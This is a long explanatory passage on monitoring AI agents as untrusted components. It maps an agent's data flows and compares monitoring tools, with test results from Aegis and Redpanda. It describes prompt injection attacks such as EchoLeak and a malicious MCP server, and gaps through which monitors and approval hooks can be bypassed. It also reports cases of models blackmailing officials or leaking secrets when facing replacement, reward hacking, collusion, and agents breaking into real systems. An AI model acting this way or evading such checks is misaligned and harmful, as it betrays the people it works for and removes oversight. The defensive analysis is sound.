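# Treating AI agents as untrusted: monitoring the content they read, transform and send

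## Why an AI agent is treated as untrusted

An AI agent is a language model, a program trained to produce text, that runs in a loop and uses other software to carry out a task. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases and internal documents. With this access, an agent can leak data or do damage without exceeding the permissions its owner gave it. One response is to treat the agent as an untrusted component, which means that the system's security does not depend on the agent behaving well.

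Content-aware monitoring puts that response into practice. A monitor, which is software outside the agent, examines what the agent reads, how it transforms that content, and what it sends. The monitor may let content through, change it, delay it or block it. A conventional access log records who opened which file and when, whereas a content-aware monitor also examines the data.

### The agent loop

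The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. The harness gives the model its standing instructions, the task and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for software to do something such as query a database, send an email or run a shell command. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far and passes everything back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit and stops.

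A model's context is all the text it has at a given step: the instructions, any documents, the results of earlier tool calls and its own earlier output. A session is one run on one task, with all its steps in order.

A customer-support agent might read tickets written by outsiders, query a customer database and search an internal wiki. It might also send email, write notes that staff and other agents share, and make web requests. If it runs 10,000 sessions a day with 20 tool calls in each, it makes 200,000 calls a day. A person who spent ten seconds on each call would need about 555 hours to review one day's traffic, or roughly seventy eight-hour shifts, so software has to do most of the monitoring.

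### Hijacking, forbidden shortcuts and plain error

The model receives everything in its context as one run of text, including the company's instructions, a customer's complaint and a page of the wiki. Nothing in the format forces it to obey the company's instructions and only read the rest. In a prompt injection attack, somebody exploits this by placing text in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts and published in May 2026, gives the example of a phishing email that gets a mail-reading agent to download malware. The obvious way to attack the support agent is through a ticket, since anybody can write one.

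Engineers have solved this kind of confusion before by separating data from instructions. Processors can mark a region of memory as data that must never run as code. Databases accept a query with slots for the user's input, so that nothing typed into a slot can become part of the command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, draws both comparisons and finds no equivalent inside a language model. Developers do put markers around untrusted text and train models to give it less authority, but the paper cites several results in which persistent attackers got past such measures. Based on these repeated failures, it conjectures that persistent attackers always will, though nobody has proved this. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, goes further and holds that the problem cannot be resolved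 within the current design of language models.

Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* cites attack figures from Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which drew on 90 days of data from AI workloads on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Malicious links routed through the outputs of models and tools made up 52% of the attack activity Microsoft observed. Attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules made up 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. These percentages exclude attacks Microsoft didn't detect and don't show how often attacks occur per session.

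Even without an attacker, an agent may pursue its task by means that its owner forbade or never thought to forbid. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they cause reboots. This is usually called specification gaming, where the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 leading models from several developers in mock companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them send email and read sensitive information on their own. When models faced replacement or had goals that conflicted with the company's, models from every developer at least sometimes resorted to acts such as blackmailing an official or passing secrets to a competitor. The testers designed the scenarios to leave few other ways to reach the goal, so the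 result shows that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would in ordinary work. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Language models also make mistakes fairly often, and when they don't know something they tend to produce something plausible instead. The support agent might find two customers with the same name, pick the wrong one and email a stranger's address to the person who wrote in. This can happen without an attacker and without the agent taking a shortcut. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla first observes that AI systems can misbehave badly even when no one is attacking them, then turns to attackers who craft their input.

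Distinguishing these causes matters because they leave different evidence. A hijacking starts from text that a monitor can, in principle, find among the agent's inputs. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut may have read nothing suspicious, so the evidence is in its actions. A mistaken email can look exactly like a correct one unless the monitor knows which address belongs to whom.

Whatever the cause, the damage occurs where the agent's output takes effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore requires the system to stop prohibited actions at that point, whether they arise from manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives (goals that differ from those the developer or owner intended). The paper leaves open whether a given model is misaligned, so "untrusted" is not an accusation. It accepts that a well-behaved model reduces the burden on the rest of the system, but the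 security argument must not depend on the model behaving well.

### Two permitted steps can make a leak

Permissions determine whether an account may open a file or use a tool. If customer A asks a support agent about a late delivery, the agent should look up A's record and email A the delivery date. If it instead looks up customer B's record and emails that to A, it has caused a data breach. An access log would show the same two entries in both cases, a permitted read and a permitted send, because the agent uses the same account and the same tools in the same order. Detecting the breach therefore requires checking the content of the email.

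The support agent has three sources, where content enters it, and three sinks, where its output takes effect or leaves. That makes nine source-sink pairs, not counting longer chains.

Tighter permissions would help with some of them. The company could stop the leak of B's record to A by limiting the database tool to the customer who opened the ticket and the email tool to that customer's address on file. But the agent could still read the wiki and email its pages to A. It could also still make web requests, which can carry text to any server on the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that permissions are harder to set for an agent than for a phone app. An app does one fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent receives a new task in ordinary language each time, and the task may change as the agent works. The right permissions change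 with the task, and deriving them reliably from a sentence of English is still an open research problem.

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and documents. PECB Insights' *The Insider You Never Hired* calls it the first publicly documented attack on an AI agent that required no click from the victim, and gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. The attack began when an outsider's email arrived in an employee's mailbox, and the employee did not have to open it. Copilot had permission to read that mailbox, and the email's text entered its context alongside internal material that the employee was entitled to see. Internal data could then leave in an automatic request for web content. The attacker did not need to steal a password or gain extra privileges, because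 each step used access that Copilot already had.

The position paper examined eleven attacks on commercial agents for violations of five security principles. All eleven broke the information-flow principle, that sensitive data must not reach places with no right to it. Six or seven broke least privilege, the principle that a component should hold only the permissions its task requires (the paper's tally conflicts with its discussion of one case). The attacks were chosen to illustrate a thesis, so the proportions carry little statistical weight. Still, the paper did not find excess permission in at least four of the cases. Information-flow control, a separate discipline from access control, limits where data may go once a program has read it.

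### The older ideas behind the approach

Most of this approach predates AI. In 1972, James P. Anderson's computer security planning study for the US Air Force described a reference monitor, a mechanism that stands between programs and the resources they use and checks each request against a policy. Anderson required that the mechanism act on every request, that no program be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

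*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this to agents almost unchanged. Its monitor may consist of several enforcement points, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for outgoing traffic, as long as together they see every action that matters before it happens and nothing can bypass them. On the second condition, the paper warns that the model may itself attack the monitor, so every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use, much as the core of an operating system must survive whatever a malicious program sends it.

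Anderson's third condition, that the monitor be small enough to verify, is hard to meet when the monitor has to judge content. A few lines of code can check whether an email contains a card number, but checking whether it discloses something confidential in new words will probably involve another language model, which nobody can verify by reading through it. A designer can keep the blocking code small and put the judgement in a separate component, but the blocking is then only as reliable as that component, which would fail Anderson's test.

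The confused deputy comes from a short paper that Norm Hardy published in 1988. It describes a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to put its debugging output in a file with the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler got its permission from one party and its instructions from another, and the system did not link the permission to the party giving the instructions.

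An AI agent is this kind of deputy, and it takes direction from anything it reads. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log shows these as normal actions by a trusted agent, which delays discovery. In the support agent example, the ticket's author corresponds to the user without rights, and the customer database corresponds to the billing file.

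Zero trust is the most recent of these ideas. The US standards agency NIST set it out in a 2020 publication, *Zero Trust Architecture*, to which the five-country guidance refers readers. Older network security checked people at the edge of the network and trusted whatever was inside. Under zero trust, the system decides on each request afresh, even if it comes from inside. The five-country guidance illustrates the risk of not doing this with a customer support scenario. A company adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts tickets. The component's access is checked once, at start-up, and the result is stored. An attacker who later compromises the component can use that stored result to reach account-management functions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

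Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (November 2025) noted that agents work in natural language, where instructions and data are intertwined, and proposed an "Agentic Zero Trust". Part of it was containment, which Charlie Bell, then the company's security chief, explained as boxing in every aspect of what agents do. IDM's *Microsoft Security Chief Warns of AI 'Double Agent'* also quotes his rule that no agent's access should exceed its role and purpose. This form of zero trust helps a good deal against a stolen identity or an outdated permission, but less against a hijacked agent, which presents a valid identity and requests things it is allowed to have. Detecting a hijacked agent therefore requires inspecting the content it handles.

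### Who holds this view

Guidance from agencies of the five governments in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance takes the most cautious view of AI agents. The agencies ask for security controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, including tool calls and the running of the model. They also ask for data loss prevention products, which recognise sensitive data and report or stop its departure, to be tuned specifically to how agents behave. They say operators should monitor internal processes as well as inputs and outputs, including what an agent stores in memory and the reasoning it writes out, and should flag any mismatch between what an agent said it would do and what it did. They also say that system designers, never the agent, should decide when an action needs a person's approval.

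The same document also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The support agent does not meet this condition because it queries the customer database. A company that runs it anyway is going against the agencies' main advice and relying on their other recommendations to compensate. The guidance reports no test of how much leakage its controls prevent, and it warns that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate agent security reliably.

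Microsoft reached a similar architecture from different reasoning, and did not tell customers to hold back. On 10 October 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay on X titled "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". He argued that engineers can usually trace what a conventional program did to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's output to particular training data or settings, and companies are giving such models sensitive data and the power to act. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) quotes his remedy, which is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The vendor supplies the model, and the customer decides what it may reach and do, through controls that the model can neither override nor extend. Clubic's *Pour le patron de Microsoft, l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite*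 reports that the essay bases this on a security principle of the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanisms governing its permissions. The essay thus applies to models what Anderson's reference monitor required for programs.

Nadella wants companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, and he wants every meaningful action to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. He also insists on access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but does not rely on it because no one can yet guarantee that it reflects how the model arrived at its output. Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks* reports his warning against "nested black boxes", in which an opaque model works inside an opaque harness while another opaque model monitors it.

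Nine days later the company announced products including Guardian Agents, AI agents that supervise other agents, which is in tension with that warning. In a post titled "Securing the Agentic Insider", quoted by Business Today, Microsoft's security head Hayete Gallot wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whatever their origin, for two reasons. First, training rewards results, which often leads to reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what the scorer intended. Second, nobody has optimised models for the norms and judgement of a particular workplace. Gallot added that agents in companies frequently have more permissions than they need and may collude with one another without any outside compromise. She therefore emphasises the second cause of distrust, the forbidden shortcut, whereas Nadella emphasises error and compromise.

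The insider comparison predates both statements. Security services define an insider as someone who does harm through authorised access, knowingly or not, so an AI agent can fit the definition regardless of its intentions. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had already listed fraud, data theft, sabotage and espionage among the things an AI insider could in principle do. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the idea to models inside government agencies. It argues that the risk can be functionally indistinguishable from the risk posed by human staff, and that existing insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by several model developers, has a different emphasis. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility among developers,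 deployers and users, and notes that securing agents reduces usability and adds friction.

### The seller's interest

Microsoft sells the safeguards it recommends. The front page of its security blog introduces agents as "your newest insiders" and, in the next line, names products for containing them. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) reports a TechCrunch writer's complaint that Microsoft's position is self-serving because the company has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, sells cloud services to OpenAI, builds its own models, and would like customers to buy safeguards from it rather than from the labs. Windows Central remarks that Microsoft is making agents more powerful while calling the underlying models untrustworthy. Microsoft is not the only advocate with a commercial interest, since the affiliations on *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* include Gray Swan AI, an AI security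 company.

This is a good reason to discount some of these parties' claims, especially about how large the threat is and how well a given product meets it. Azure's 52% figure is one such claim. The case for distrusting agents depends much less on anyone's word. Readers can work out for themselves that a permitted read and a permitted send may together leak data. Outsiders found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's own product. The Five Eyes agencies have no monitoring product to sell, and a company that followed their first piece of advice would run fewer agents and need less monitoring.

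Under30CEO defends the principle by comparing it to outside auditing, which companies use because whoever does the work should not be the only one to check it. The comparison also applies to Microsoft. A customer who gets the model, agent, cloud and monitor from one supplier has put the controls outside the model, as Nadella asks, but that supplier still has much of the authority over the AI it provides.

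## Mapping data flows and placing the monitors

Before a company decides how to inspect content, it has to know what its agent can read and where the agent's output can go. It then has to choose where in the system to put the inspection software. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses the term "reachable surface" for the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory of all their agents, including pilots, that records each agent's owner, purpose and reachable surface.

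### Listing sources, sinks and stores

The mapping can start with the tools, which give the support agent three sources (tickets, the customer database and the wiki) and three sinks (email, shared notes and web requests). Some tools are both a source and a sink. A web request, for example, sends text out and brings a page back. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to this double role. The mailbox or ticket queue that an agent has permission to use also feeds it text from strangers.

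The shared notes are also a store, a place where content stays after a step ends and an agent can read it later. If the agent copies a customer's ticket into a note on Monday, another agent may read the note on Tuesday as a colleague's work. Shared files, search indexes and long-term memory carry the same risk. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) traced what personal-assistant agents such as OpenClaw load into the context before the model starts on a request: session state, earlier conversations, user preferences, long-term memory, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. Skills are written instructions for combining tools, and they often come from third parties. All four agents the researchers tested put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context.

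Tool descriptions belong on the map because the model reads them too. Surapani and colleagues warn that a malicious tool's description can get the agent to send data to an attacker.

Some sinks are easy to overlook because they don't look like ways to send data. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the whole context at every step. The harness usually keeps a log of the session, which anyone with access to it can read. Pirch and colleagues point out that the intermediate messages in the log may hold sensitive data that the user never sees. An agent may also start a second agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of the job. The instructions it gives the sub-agent are an output, and the sub-agent's answer is an input. The sub-agent may also have its own memory and credentials.

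Web pages, notes and tool descriptions bring the support agent's sources to six. The model provider and the log bring its sinks to five, so there are thirty source-sink pairs instead of nine, even without sub-agents. The table below gives one possible map. It leaves out the provider and the log because they receive nearly everything, and the main decisions about them are whom to trust and how long to keep the data.

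| Source | Data class | Permitted sink | Forbidden sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Outsider's text, perhaps with personal data or planted instructions | Email to the ticket's author; shared notes, if marked as customer text | Other email; web requests |
| Record of the ticket's author | Personal data | Email to the author's address on file | Other email; shared notes; web requests |
| Records of other customers | Other people's personal data | None | All |
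| Published help pages on the wiki | Public | All | None |
| Staff-only wiki pages | Confidential | Shared notes | Email; web requests |
| Fetched web pages | Public but untrusted | Email to the ticket's author | Shared notes, unless marked as outside text |
| Shared notes | As strict as the strictest item copied into them | Other shared notes | Email and web requests, until somebody clears the text |
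| Tool descriptions | Configuration, perhaps by a third party | None needed | All |

The customer database has two rows because the ticket's author determines which record may go into an email, even though the database is one tool with one permission. The wiki also has two, since only some of its pages are public. Each entry should be specific enough for software to check. A program can compare a recipient with the address on file, but it has nothing to compare for a rule such as "share only what is helpful."

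The map goes out of date as tools change. An update may let a read-only connector write data, and OpenAI recommends blocking new actions of this kind until their owner has reviewed them. It also recommends testing tools in combination, because an agent that can both access sensitive data and send messages could disclose that data.

### Removing a flow instead of monitoring it

A company can remove some of these flows. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned against giving the same agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attack such as EchoLeak needs all three, so removing any one stops it. Willison counts almost any outgoing request as external communication, including a request to load an image.

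Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 14 attempts will more likely than not succeed at least once.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turned the warning into a design rule. Until prompt injection can be detected and refused reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

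- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's Rule of Two covers more cases than Willison's trifecta. If planted text gets an agent to delete production records, the Rule of Two applies but the trifecta does not, because no data leaves.

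Meta describes several designs. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's personal data, so it must ask before booking anything and may open only addresses that trusted sources returned. A research assistant browses freely but runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to production systems reads only material from trusted authors. An agent's configuration may also change during a session. For example, it may browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal data.

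The support agent has all three properties, and each is hard to give up. It has to read outsiders' text to answer tickets. Without the customer database, it could answer general questions but couldn't say when a parcel will arrive. If every session ends in one email and a person spends thirty seconds approving each, the approvals take about 83 hours a day. Meta concedes that its rule fits some sought-after uses badly, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

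In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that the agents companies already use often have the full trifecta. Willison partly blames standards that encourage users to combine tools from different sources. But a single tool can be enough to complete the trifecta. A connector for GitHub, a site where developers share code, could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes.

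Narrowing each property can still remove much of the danger. Suppose the company limits the database and email tools to the ticket's author, lets the wiki tool return only published pages, and blocks web requests. The agent still reads untrusted text, handles private data and sends email, so it doesn't satisfy the Rule of Two. But an attacker who hijacks it through a ticket can get little by email beyond their own record. The shared notes remain a problem because they can carry planted text into another agent's session and may already contain other customers' data. The agent's answers may also get worse without the staff pages and the web.

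Meta warns that its rule does not address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that never reads an outsider's text can still email the wrong person, so a company that follows the rule still has data flows to monitor.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), whose authors work for companies that sell security and MCP products, describes the protocol's three parts. The host is the application that runs the agent. The client, inside the host, sends requests and receives replies. The server gives access to an outside system, such as a ticket queue or a database, and offers tools to call, resources to read and reusable templates called prompts. The client requests a list of the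 server's tools, the model picks one, the client sends the call, and the server's result goes into the model's context.

MCP helps a monitor because calls to very different systems arrive in one format. It also makes the map harder to keep complete, since users can connect servers without an engineer. The protocol doesn't enforce authentication or access rules. Errico and colleagues cite research by the security company Knostic, which found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication.

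They also describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that silently copied every outgoing email to an attacker. A monitor between the agent and that server would have read an ordinary request to send an email, because the server itself added the attacker as a recipient.

### Six places to observe content

A monitor can read content at several points between the model and the outside world. A model gateway is a program that carries all requests to the model and its replies. The tool boundary lies between the agent and its tools, and an MCP gateway is one way to build it. Hooks are places in the harness where a developer can insert a check. The operating system controls files, programs and network connections on the agent's machine. The network exit is where traffic leaves the company, and the data platform is the database or document system.

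| Observation point | Content it can read in the clear | Context it lacks | What it can stop | What goes around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | The whole context and the model's reply, including proposed tool calls | What a tool really does; the current state of the data | A request to the model; a proposed tool call | Model calls through another account; scripts that use tools without the model |
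| Tool boundary | Arguments sent to a tool and results that return | The task, and the source of each argument | A call, or part of a call or result | Directly connected tools; a tool's hidden actions; a final answer that uses no tool |
| Hooks in the agent program | Whatever the harness exposes, including plans, memory and messages to sub-agents | Activity outside that framework | Steps that the framework submits to the hook | Agents on other frameworks; parallel steps; programs the agent starts |
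| Operating system | Local file contents and program launches, but usually not encrypted traffic | The purpose of an action | File changes, new programs and connections | Tools on other machines |
| Network exit | Destinations, and content if the company decrypts the traffic | The task and the source of the content | Outgoing requests | Local tools; traffic that starts on a provider's servers |
| Data platform | Queries, and the records they return | The person and task behind the query | Reads and writes | Copies in notes, exports and search indexes |

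Surapani and colleagues find that a check placed closer to the data than to the model is better able to enforce its decisions but has less information about the task. Often the only information available at the data platform is which account made a query, so a check there, like an access log, can't distinguish a proper look-up from a mistaken one.

Hooks have more context, but they depend on the framework to run them properly. One common hook pauses the agent until a person approves an action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested such controls in six open-source frameworks with small scripted programs. Five could require approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could run while the approval was pending. If the support agent proposes an email and a shared note together and the email needs approval, the framework may post the note before anyone has decided.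 In tests with live models and unmodified frameworks, another action ran while an approval was pending in 215 of 1,200 runs.

In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear, though planted text could trigger it reliably. Khan moved the check into a separate program that every action must pass, which added about a millisecond to each change. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on code inside the agent, which may vary between deployments or be misconfigured. Its gateway records which agent delegated what to which tool but deliberately doesn't read the content. That record would help an investigator find the sub-agent that sent an email, but it wouldn't show whether the email contained the wrong customer's address.

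The operating system can stop actions that a tool never declared. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a malicious tool may receive acceptable arguments and then start other programs or open files outside its stated purpose. But the operating system cannot tell whether a file write follows from good reasoning or from a poisoned memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with a web browser. The operating system can control which directories the browser writes to, but only the browser can decide which cookies to send to which site. *AgentKernel* uses the agent's identity, inputs and memory to list what a tool should need, and has the operating system enforce that list before the tool starts.

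Checks at the network exit cover any program on the company's network, whatever framework it uses. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) places a separate program beside the agent to check outgoing traffic, so an attack on the agent is less likely to disable the check. The design does not yet filter what the agent receives. Its fixed rules also work best when the company knows all its agents in advance, which is not the case when an agent starts new sub-agents during a task.

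Approving a destination still leaves open which data an agent may send there. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested this with a coding agent that sometimes had to upload a report. The agent ran in a sandbox with no network access, and in some configurations a program outside the sandbox delivered any request that a guard had approved. The study consisted of 110 pilot runs and 300 runs on a larger set of tasks.

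The sandbox alone allowed no observed harm, but it also blocked legitimate uploads, and the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the pilot and 12 of 24 in the larger set. The delivery program restored the uploads but also delivered secrets, because the guard checked only each request's destination. A simple content check let all the harmless work through but missed two attacks in the larger set that sent only part of the text it was looking for. Singh and Srinivasa show that two controls can each work as designed and still let a secret out when combined, but they used one model and tasks they wrote themselves, so their counts are weak evidence of how often such leaks occur elsewhere.

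### Aegis: checking a call before it runs

Aegis, an open-source system from March 2026 designed for 14 agent frameworks, combines a hook with a separate checking service (Yuan, Su and Zhao, *AEGIS*, 2026). It modifies the library the harness uses to call the model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, Aegis suspends the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to the service.

The service first extracts all text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and treats the call as suspicious if there is too much to extract. It then compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, sensitive files and personal data. Finally, it applies the company's rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, who has five minutes to decide. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so anyone checking the log can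 detect later changes.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that Yuan and colleagues assembled from known techniques, but only two of the attacks were attempts to send data out. Even if those two were a random sample of such attempts, blocking both would be compatible with a true blocking rate as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. The attack categories also largely match those of Aegis's patterns, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants.

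Aegis raised six false alarms on 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At that rate, the support agent's 200,000 calls a day would produce 2,400 false alarms. All six in the test came from legitimate database queries that matched one pattern, so a company could probably lower the rate by adjusting the rule for its database tool. The median delay, measured over 1,000 calls, was 8.3 milliseconds, while a typical model reply takes a second or more.

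For the support agent, the main limitation is that Aegis checks a tool's inputs but not its outputs, so a ticket with planted instructions would enter the context unchecked. When the agent later tries to send an email, a pattern for personal data can detect an address in it but cannot identify whose address it is. Aegis also doesn't cover calls that bypass the modified library.

### Redpanda's out-of-band enforcement

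A monitor at the tool boundary can also change content as it passes. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe such a system from their employer, Redpanda Data, in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They call it out-of-band policy enforcement because the rules run outside the agent's reasoning and the agent cannot alter them. Redpanda runs a production version, but the paper's tests used a simplified prototype that the company released.

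A component called a connector translates each tool call into an action, a resource and the fields involved. The system then permits the call, denies it or holds it for an outside decision. It can narrow a permitted query before the database receives it. When the response comes back, the system drops forbidden records, removes or masks fields, and searches the remaining text for patterns such as credentials. Only the filtered response enters the model's context.

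The data's owner limits what any agent may do with it, and the builder of a particular agent can only add restrictions. The system joins the owner's and builder's query conditions with "and", applies the lower of their limits on the number of records, and keeps only the fields that both allow. For example, if the owner allows access to customers' names, orders and addresses, and the support agent's builder allows access to the name, orders and payment history of the ticket's author, the agent receives only that customer's name and orders.

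Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules makes no difference and that the builder's restrictions can't widen what the owner allowed. The proof assumes that every call passes through the boundary and that the connector describes every relevant field correctly. It also assumes that the platform, not the agent, supplies the agent's identity, since an agent could otherwise escape its restrictions by claiming to be another agent.

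The need for a correct description makes the approach harder to apply to existing MCP servers. Until a revision in mid-2025, MCP gave tools no way to declare the structure of their results. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared this structure. For the other tools, somebody has to write the description and keep it accurate when the server changes.

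The tests used mock versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT departments. The researchers ran each of 71 tasks three times under each of 17 combinations of model and safeguards, for 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) received six written rules on handling data and ran with and without the boundary. The table also includes agents with neither the rules nor the boundary. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the outcomes marked with an asterisk.

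| Share of trials | No safeguards | Written rules | Written rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Protected fact disclosed in any wording* | 30.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested job done* | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work done without a violation* | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

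Violations fell from 57.6% of trials without the boundary to 0.2% with it. A violation means that protected data entered the context, that an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or that the agent completed a forbidden change. Most of the violations without the boundary were of data entering the context, which an agent often can't avoid because an unfiltered tool returns protected fields along with everything else. For a company mainly worried about what its agent tells people, the fall in exact disclosures from 3.7% to 0.2% is more relevant, and the written rules had already prevented many of these. Keeping protected data out of the context is still useful, because anything in the context is available to the next tool call.

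The 71 tasks came from 35 groups of related scenarios. When Millstone and colleagues gave each group equal weight, the boundary reduced the violation rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). On 20 of the tasks, another model acted as an attacker and revised its requests after each reply. It caused violations in 173 of 231 completed runs without the boundary and 2 of 227 with it.

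Task completion fell from 79.1% to 60.9% with the boundary in place, but the drop mixes correct refusals with permitted work that agents failed to finish. The judge counted whether the agent did what the request asked, even when the rules should have stopped it. The correct outcome was a denial for ten of the 71 tasks and a hold for two, and the judge scored all twelve as failures when the boundary was in place. Even a perfect agent could therefore have completed only 59 tasks, or 83%. Agents behind the boundary completed 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which it narrowed a request or response, and 90.0% of the five it left unchanged. Five unchanged tasks are too few to show how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work.

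The share of trials in which the agent completed allowed work without a violation rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, and the rise was similar with GPT-5 as a second judge. This measure favours the boundary because it counts a trial as a failure whenever protected data entered the context, even if the agent never disclosed it.

Further tests with Claude Sonnet added the system's controls in stages. Controls on whole records prevented violations in 46.7% of trials, because permitted records still contained protected fields. Removing fields raised the figure to 69.4%, masking other fields and restricting changes raised it to 88.6%, and searching the remaining text raised it to 100%. A company that relies on its database to decide which records an agent may read would have only the first of these protections. In another test, a reviewer model checked the agent's messages in place of the boundary, and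 violations occurred in 58.6% of trials. The reviewer read each message after the data had entered the context and any forbidden change had been made.

The boundary did not stop agents from inferring protected information. In four trials, the agent worked out a protected email address from a visible name and the usual address format, then included it in its final answer, although it had never received the address. In another, an agent learned about a hidden field from the number of records that matched its queries. The tests did not cover live services, MCP connections, how human approval is handled, or limits on what an agent may collect over many calls. Redpanda designed both the system and the tasks, but it released the transcripts and code so others can check the results.

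### Placing monitors around the support agent

OpenAI recommends putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For the support agent's database, email and notes, the monitor should sit at the tool boundary, where it can compare a record or a recipient with the ticket. The monitor must get the ticket author's name from the ticketing system, since a hijacked or mistaken agent could supply the wrong one. If the company continues to allow web requests, it can restrict them at the network exit to a short list of addresses. It can then use the operating system to prevent the agent from starting other programs, which might send data without any tool call showing it.

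A model gateway adds a record of what the agent had read before each call. Without that record, an investigator who finds a misdirected email may not be able to tell whether a planted instruction or a mistake caused it. The record also holds customers' data, so OpenAI advises companies to collect only the content a review needs and to protect it.

The company can then go through the map row by row and check that some monitor can read each kind of content before it reaches a forbidden sink. For customer records this is fairly simple, because the database has a field for the customer's identity. Staff-only wiki pages are harder. The agent may legitimately email the ticket's author, and the recipient's address and the tool's name don't show whether the message discloses a confidential page, so the monitor has to inspect the message itself.

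## Inspecting what an agent reads and sends

A content monitor checks what the agent reads for planted instructions and for data the task doesn't need. It also checks whether what the agent sends contains protected data and whether the recipient has a right to that data.

The six available methods are pattern matching, exact matching, document fingerprints, planted markers, trained classifiers, and language models used as judges. They differ in how much they depend on the exact wording of the text and how much they cost to run.

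### Patterns and checksums

A pattern describes the shape of a piece of data, such as the 16 digits of most payment card numbers. Shape alone causes many false alarms, because an order number or a parcel number may also have 16 digits. Card numbers have a further property that helps. The last digit is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the others, and software can verify it with the Luhn test:

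1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. Where doubling gives more than 9, subtract 9.
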